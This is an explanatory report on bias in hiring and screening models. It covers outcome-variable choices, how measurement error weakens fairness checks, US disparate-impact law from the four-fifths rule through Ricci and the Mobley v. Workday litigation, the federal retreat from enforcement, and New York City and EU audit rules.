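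Benson and colleagues estimated how each approach would affect promotions at the retailer they studied. If the retailer ignored both sex and potential ratings, the gap between men's and women's yearly promotion rates would shrink from 1.7 to 0.6 percentage points, but the people promoted would perform slightly worse, because potential ratings contain some information about future performance. If it instead raised the potential rating of every woman with the top performance rating by one step, the gap would disappear and the people promoted would perform better. They present this adjustment as a demonstration rather than a policy, since supervisors who knew about it could lower women's ratings in advance. They measured success by the next year's performance rating, so the estimates also depend on how fair those ratings are.

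An employer could also train its model only on records from fair settings, such as days with unbiased managers. In the invented firm, this gives the right answer, 100 for both groups. But it could leave little data. At the supermarkets, only 482 of the 4,371 working days were mainly under unbiased managers, and about 135 of those would have been minority cashiers' days, based on the minority's share of the workforce. The chain would also have to test its managers for bias. Almost a quarter of them had no score in the study, and managers might be less willing to take the test if the results had consequences. Bias would still affect some of the remaining records, because minority cashiers scanned more slowly for the rest of the week after a day with a more biased manager.

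Training on data from fair settings also doesn't solve the selective labels problem. If the supermarkets set a higher bar for minority applicants, the minority cashiers they hired were unusually good, which would explain why they served 9 per cent more customers on fair days. A model trained on those days could show bias reversal and rank minority applicants above equally able majority applicants. Across all the records, the two groups performed about equally, so the errors from biased managers and selective hiring roughly cancelled out. An employer that corrected only one of these errors could get less accurate predictions than if it had corrected neither.

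### How much error a fairness check can stand

All of these repairs assume that workers have a true productivity, which the measure can get wrong. Fawkes and colleagues question this with the example of a firm that trains a screener on performance reviews because it cannot measure "employee quality". In their view, quality has many sides and depends on what people choose to value, so no one can measure it directly and objectively. Some measures are still better than others. Whatever an employer values in a cashier, it has no reason to count the effect of a biased manager against her. But two careful employers could choose different outcome variables for the same job and rank the same applicants differently without either making a mistake.

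The firm in the example then uses the same reviews to check its screener against standard fairness measures. If the reviews underrate a group, the check will contain the same error. Fawkes and colleagues looked at 14 datasets commonly used to test fairness methods, in fields including finance, criminal justice and employment. They judged that 69 per cent had a flawed or loosely defined outcome and 85 per cent had outcomes that the decision-maker's other policies could influence. Every dataset had at least one of the problems they looked for, which also included missing outcomes. They also calculated how far realistic amounts of error in the data could shift the results of fairness checks, and found that many checks became uninformative.

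Demographic parity, which compares the share of each group that the model selects, held up best. Measures of predictive parity, which compare how well the people selected from each group turn out, held up worst. Suppose a screener picks 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, and reviewers later rate 60 of those from A and 57 of those from B as good workers. The screener appears slightly too generous to B. But if the reviewers wrongly marked down one in twenty of the good workers in B, the true number for B is also 60. If they wrongly marked down one in ten, it is about 63, and the screener appears too hard on B. The share selected stays the same throughout because it doesn't depend on the reviews, but for that reason it also doesn't show whether the screener chose well.

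An employer can do this calculation for its own screener, but it can't tell from the reviews alone whether an error of one in twenty is plausible. For that, it needs some workers for whom it has both reviews and a better measure of productivity. The retail chain had both ratings and sales figures for 1,062 of the nearly 30,000 employees on its management track.

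## What employment law asks of an employer that finds a disparity

An American employer that finds a gap in its hiring can break the law by leaving things as they are or by the way it responds. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, forbids both disparate impact and disparate treatment, and a step meant to fix a disparate impact can itself be disparate treatment. The invented employer from the worked example, whose recruiters hired 25 per cent of the men who applied and 15 per cent of the women, must consider both rules.

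### The four-fifths rule and validation

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Here the ratio is 15 ÷ 25, or 60 per cent. To pass, the firm would have had to hire 20 per cent of the women, which is 800 instead of 600. The rule is only a rule of thumb, because a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically significant, and a larger one may not if few people applied.

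In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employee can bring a disparate-impact claim over decisions left to managers' judgement. An employer that stops using screening software and goes back to its recruiters can therefore still face such a claim.

A ratio of 60 per cent does not prove prejudice, but the employer must then show that its way of choosing people is related to the job, which the Guidelines call validation. The kind of validation most relevant to a hiring model requires a correlation between people's scores and some important part of their performance at work, normally one that would occur by chance less than one time in twenty.

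A model trained on past hiring decisions is hard to validate, because close agreement with the selectors, like that at St George's, is not evidence of how well anyone does the job. A screener trained to predict workers' output has a better chance, because testing it on held-out records already resembles a validation study. The Guidelines let an employer use production rate, error rate, lateness, absence or length of service without a full job analysis, provided it can show that the measure matters in its workplace.

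But they also tell employers to check every measure for anything that would unfairly change a group's scores, and to take particular care with supervisors' ratings. The French cashiers' scanning speeds would have needed that check. The workers in the study should, as far as feasible, resemble the people normally available for the job. An employer that has output records only for the people its recruiters chose will find that resemblance hard to show.

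### New Haven's discarded exams

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave exams to 118 firefighters who wanted to become lieutenants or captains. The pass rates were:

| Exam | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Every minority pass rate was below 60 per cent of the white pass rate. Because the city had to choose from the top scorers, it could not have promoted any Black candidate to the vacant posts. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others threatened to sue if it didn't. The civil service board split two to two, so the city discarded the results. A group of white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter, all of whom had passed, sued.

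In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, for firefighters who sued New Haven for throwing out the results of its promotion exams. Justice Kennedy wrote that throwing out the results because of the race of those who passed was disparate treatment. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. The pass rates alone were not enough, because the city would lose such a case only if the exams were not job-related, or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less effect on minorities. The firm that wrote the exams had interviewed officers and ridden along with them to learn what the jobs involved. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought the city had good reason to doubt the exams. The written part counted for 60 per cent of the mark because the union contract required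 it, and nobody had shown that this proportion picked better officers.

An employer that runs a screener on this year's applicants, sees that women did badly and throws out the ranking for that reason alone is in much the same position as New Haven. Kennedy gave employers more freedom before a test is in use, when they may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. Training a new model on a different outcome variable for next year's applicants is closer to design. In an earlier case, *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), a federal appeals court likewise upheld a police entrance exam that a New York county had redesigned to reduce its adverse effect on minority applicants and scored the same way for everyone.

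The employer's reason for dropping a model also matters. If it drops the model because the model copies recruiters' tastes, and those tastes don't predict good work, that reason would hold whichever group had lost out. The employer would do well to write the reason down before it looks at who gains from the new model.

Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust the results of employment tests, or use different pass marks, because of race, sex or another protected trait. Employers therefore cannot add points to women's scores. An exploration bonus that depends on race also risks breaking this rule, as does a screener that uses sex as a predictor and so scores two otherwise identical applicants differently. The diagnostic model in the worked example needs data on sex, but the employer does not use that model to make decisions about applicants. Keeping it separate from the screener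 can reduce the employer's legal risk.

An employer that follows *Ricci* can still be sued for disparate impact. Kennedy suggested that New Haven could defend itself against a later disparate-impact suit by citing the Court's decision, but two years later an appeals court allowed a Black firefighter to sue over the 60 per cent weighting of the written exam.

### Is a better outcome variable an alternative?

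Even when an employer proves that its method is job-related, an applicant can win under Title VII by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less disparate impact and showing that the employer refuses to adopt it. Under the Guidelines, an employer that carries out a validity study should itself look for alternatives, and when two methods are about equally valid, it should choose the one with less adverse impact.

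A model trained on a different outcome variable seems to fit this description, though American courts do not appear to have ruled on the point. It will be hard to prove that such a model is equally valid. At the retail chain that Benson and colleagues studied, ignoring both sex and the supervisors' potential ratings would have narrowed the promotion gap at a small cost in performance. An employee would argue that the cost is small enough for the two methods to count as substantially equal, and the chain would dispute that. Raising the ratings of high-performing women did best in their estimates, but the 1991 rule forbids that kind of change.

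The word "refuses" also limits the duty, because an employer that has never considered another outcome variable has not obviously refused one. The statute's wording therefore bars an employer from turning down a less discriminatory outcome variable once somebody has shown that it works. Only the Guidelines expect the employer to look for one, and they are guidance that the government now plans to withdraw.

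### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on hiring software is against Workday, a vendor whose platform employers use to collect and screen applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and that every employer rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection by 1:50 a.m. He sued Workday in February 2023, and three other applicants have since joined him.

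*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, let most of the case proceed. Workday argued that the law on employers did not apply to a software company. Judge Rita Lin held that it could be liable as the employers' agent, because Mobley alleged that employers had given it the job of rejecting applicants. She asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that sells employers a tool it knows will screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, when the employers do not know this. If the vendor were not liable, it seemed, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. She wrote that a spreadsheet an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40 is different because it plays no part in the decision.

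Lin dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. She allowed the disparate-impact claims, partly because Mobley alleged that the tools learnt from biased data. His complaint also cited Amazon's abandoned model as an algorithm with a disparate impact on women, which she counted in his favour. The Reuters report is weak evidence about Amazon's recruiters, but at that stage Mobley only had to make his claim plausible.

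In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join. Workday objected that the effect could differ from one customer to another, for instance if a tool trained itself on each employer's own staff (Law and the Workplace, 2025), but Lin did not think this prevented a joint case. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, stresses that Lin excluded applicants screened only on criteria that the employer chose.

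Workday has lost most of its attempts in 2026 to narrow the case. In March, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, although two appeals courts elsewhere had held that they cannot (HR Dive, 2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under that law a vendor is liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

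The plaintiffs asked in September for permission to sue on behalf of much larger classes of applicants. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes Workday's reply of 10 November. The company wants Lin to refuse, and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If that held for all applicants, it would be a good argument that the features were not the cause, but people who join a lawsuit are not a representative sample. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the tools discriminate.

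### What disclosure could reveal

An employer that wants to learn about its own recruiters from Workday's software needs to know what the software predicts, which Workday and the plaintiffs dispute. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing workforces. If so, the tools would work like the matching that Goodman described at Amazon, and could pass on whatever had shaped each workforce. Workday denies the allegation. Strydom describes one of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, as comparing the skills in a job posting with those in a CV. A skew in such a tool might come from the postings or the vendor's own data, and would be weak evidence about any recruiter.

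Workday also told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or identify protected characteristics. The tools could still use proxies for those characteristics. Mobley's résumé, for example, shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, so his race, sex and approximate age are easy to infer.

To settle the question, an outsider would need the outcome variable and the training data, the results for individual applicants, and any tests of the tools. Workday built the tools or acquired them when it bought HiredScore, and its lawyers control the bias tests. Workday's customers own the applicant records, and in July 2026 the court declined to make Workday hand them over. The records that the plaintiffs did obtain contain no ages, according to Bot Mutiny, so their expert could not analyse the collective's claim.

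*California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, summarises the May 2026 ruling that keeps Workday's bias tests confidential. The magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, covered the tests because lawyers had selected the data and used the results to advise the company. But she ordered Workday to produce its own workforce reports to the government, because it hires with the same tools that it sells.

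### The federal retreat

Mobley's lawsuit is private, and private lawsuits now matter more because the federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law. The EEOC then told its staff to close complaints that rested on disparate impact alone.

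On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the disparate-impact rules are unconstitutional as the EEOC has interpreted them, including in the 1978 Guidelines. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that the opinion would treat selection procedures as "presumptively job-related". Former agency officials replied that the office had relied on a separate opinion by Justice Scalia in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and had ignored how the majority reconciled the disparate-treatment and disparate-impact rules.

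NT Lakis, another law firm, reports that the federal personnel office removed the Guidelines from its own hiring rules on 31 July 2026, with little practical effect on private employers. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, but had issued no final rule when the article appeared. In July the EEOC (2026) also proposed to end the workforce reports that large employers file each year, the same kind of document that the court made Workday produce.

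Title VII remains in force. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and courts do not have to adopt the executive branch's reading of it. States have also been adding their own rules. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

The retreat does make it riskier for an employer to discard results because of race. Under *Ricci*, the employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case, and that is harder to claim if the government thinks such cases should rarely succeed. Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission* explains that employers running voluntary affirmative-action programmes can also no longer rely on the safe harbour in the EEOC's guidelines on such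 plans, which the agency has withdrawn.

### New York's audits and the EU's AI Act

Unlike federal law, New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The auditor calculates the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, for sex and for race and ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary. The invented employer's summary would show a ratio of 0.60. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could keep using the tool, but applicants' lawyers could see the ratio on its website.

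The audit does not cover age, so it would not have tested Mobley's main surviving claim, and the auditor need not ask what the tool predicts. The requirement applies only to tools that largely replace human discretion, which lets some employers decide that theirs do not. Mills puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day, but few firms have had reason to expect it. In December 2025 the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies.

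The European Union's AI Act classes software for filtering applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk. The software's provider, which may be an employer that builds its own, must examine the training data for bias and keep technical documentation. Employers that use the software must keep its logs for at least six months. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so employers have to check which date applies.

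European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and some other traits, which an auditor needs to compare how a tool treats different groups. The Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, if other data would not be enough. They must protect the records, share them with nobody else and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The data protection restrictions do not cover sex and age, so an employer can check for bias on those more easily. As adopted, the Act's permission covers only high-risk systems, so it may not cover a model of past decisions that an employer builds only to study its recruiters and never uses to score applicants.

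### The legal risk of looking

An audit creates evidence against the firm that runs it. Before the invented employer builds its model, its files hold 10,000 applications. Afterwards they also hold a document showing that a woman's score rises if someone changes her recorded sex. A jury may well read that as prejudice, and if unrecorded portfolios were the explanation, the firm will struggle to prove it. If the firm also tries several outcome variables and keeps the one that is worst for women, its files will contain the less discriminatory alternative that a plaintiff has to identify.

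The Workday ruling offers employers a way to protect the results of bias tests from disclosure. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers from the law firm Houston Harbaugh, treats the ruling as a "roadmap". It says that lawyers should choose the data and define the comparisons from the start, for the purpose of giving legal advice, and that the company should keep the results out of regulatory filings. A routine audit that the company tries to reclassify after a complaint will probably not be protected. A company that argues in court that its tests found no bias also risks having to disclose them.

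Keeping test results secret defeats much of the purpose of testing for bias, because recruiters can correct a pattern in their decisions only if someone shows it to them. Workday limited access to its tests to people who needed them to give legal advice. An employer that shares its results with recruiters will find it hard to claim later that they were confidential legal advice. The ruling also gives an employer no access to its vendor's tests, and Strydom advises employers to gather their own evidence that their screening is fair.

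Kleinberg and colleagues would instead have the law require firms to store their training data, outcome variable and trainer. An outsider could then rerun the trainer with a different outcome variable and measure how much accuracy the firm would lose. The result would answer the question about alternatives with figures, much as St George's written rules let the Commission for Racial Equality prove its case, and it would protect honest employers as well as their applicants. Requiring every firm to keep these records would also remove the current advantage of not looking for disparities, since careful employers would no longer be the only ones with incriminating files.

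Employers have reasonable objections. The training data contain applicants' private details, and a claim on behalf of thousands of people can be expensive even for a firm that did nothing wrong.

Staying ignorant of a disparity protects an employer less than it may seem to. The hiring rates for men and women are in its files whether or not it builds a model, and a plaintiff's expert can calculate the ratio in minutes. The Supreme Court held in *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010) that each new use of a discriminatory test can open a new claim, so an employer can still be sued over an old screener. On Lin's reasoning, knowing about a disparity does not by itself make it intentional discrimination. Under California rules that took effect in October 2025, a court may consider whether an employer tested for bias, so a failure to test can count against it.

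Federal rules require most private employers to keep hiring records for only one year, while California now requires four. The company in Cowgill's experiment trained its model on four years of applications. A firm that deletes its files as soon as federal law allows could not train such a model, and would have few records left for anyone examining its recruiters' decisions.
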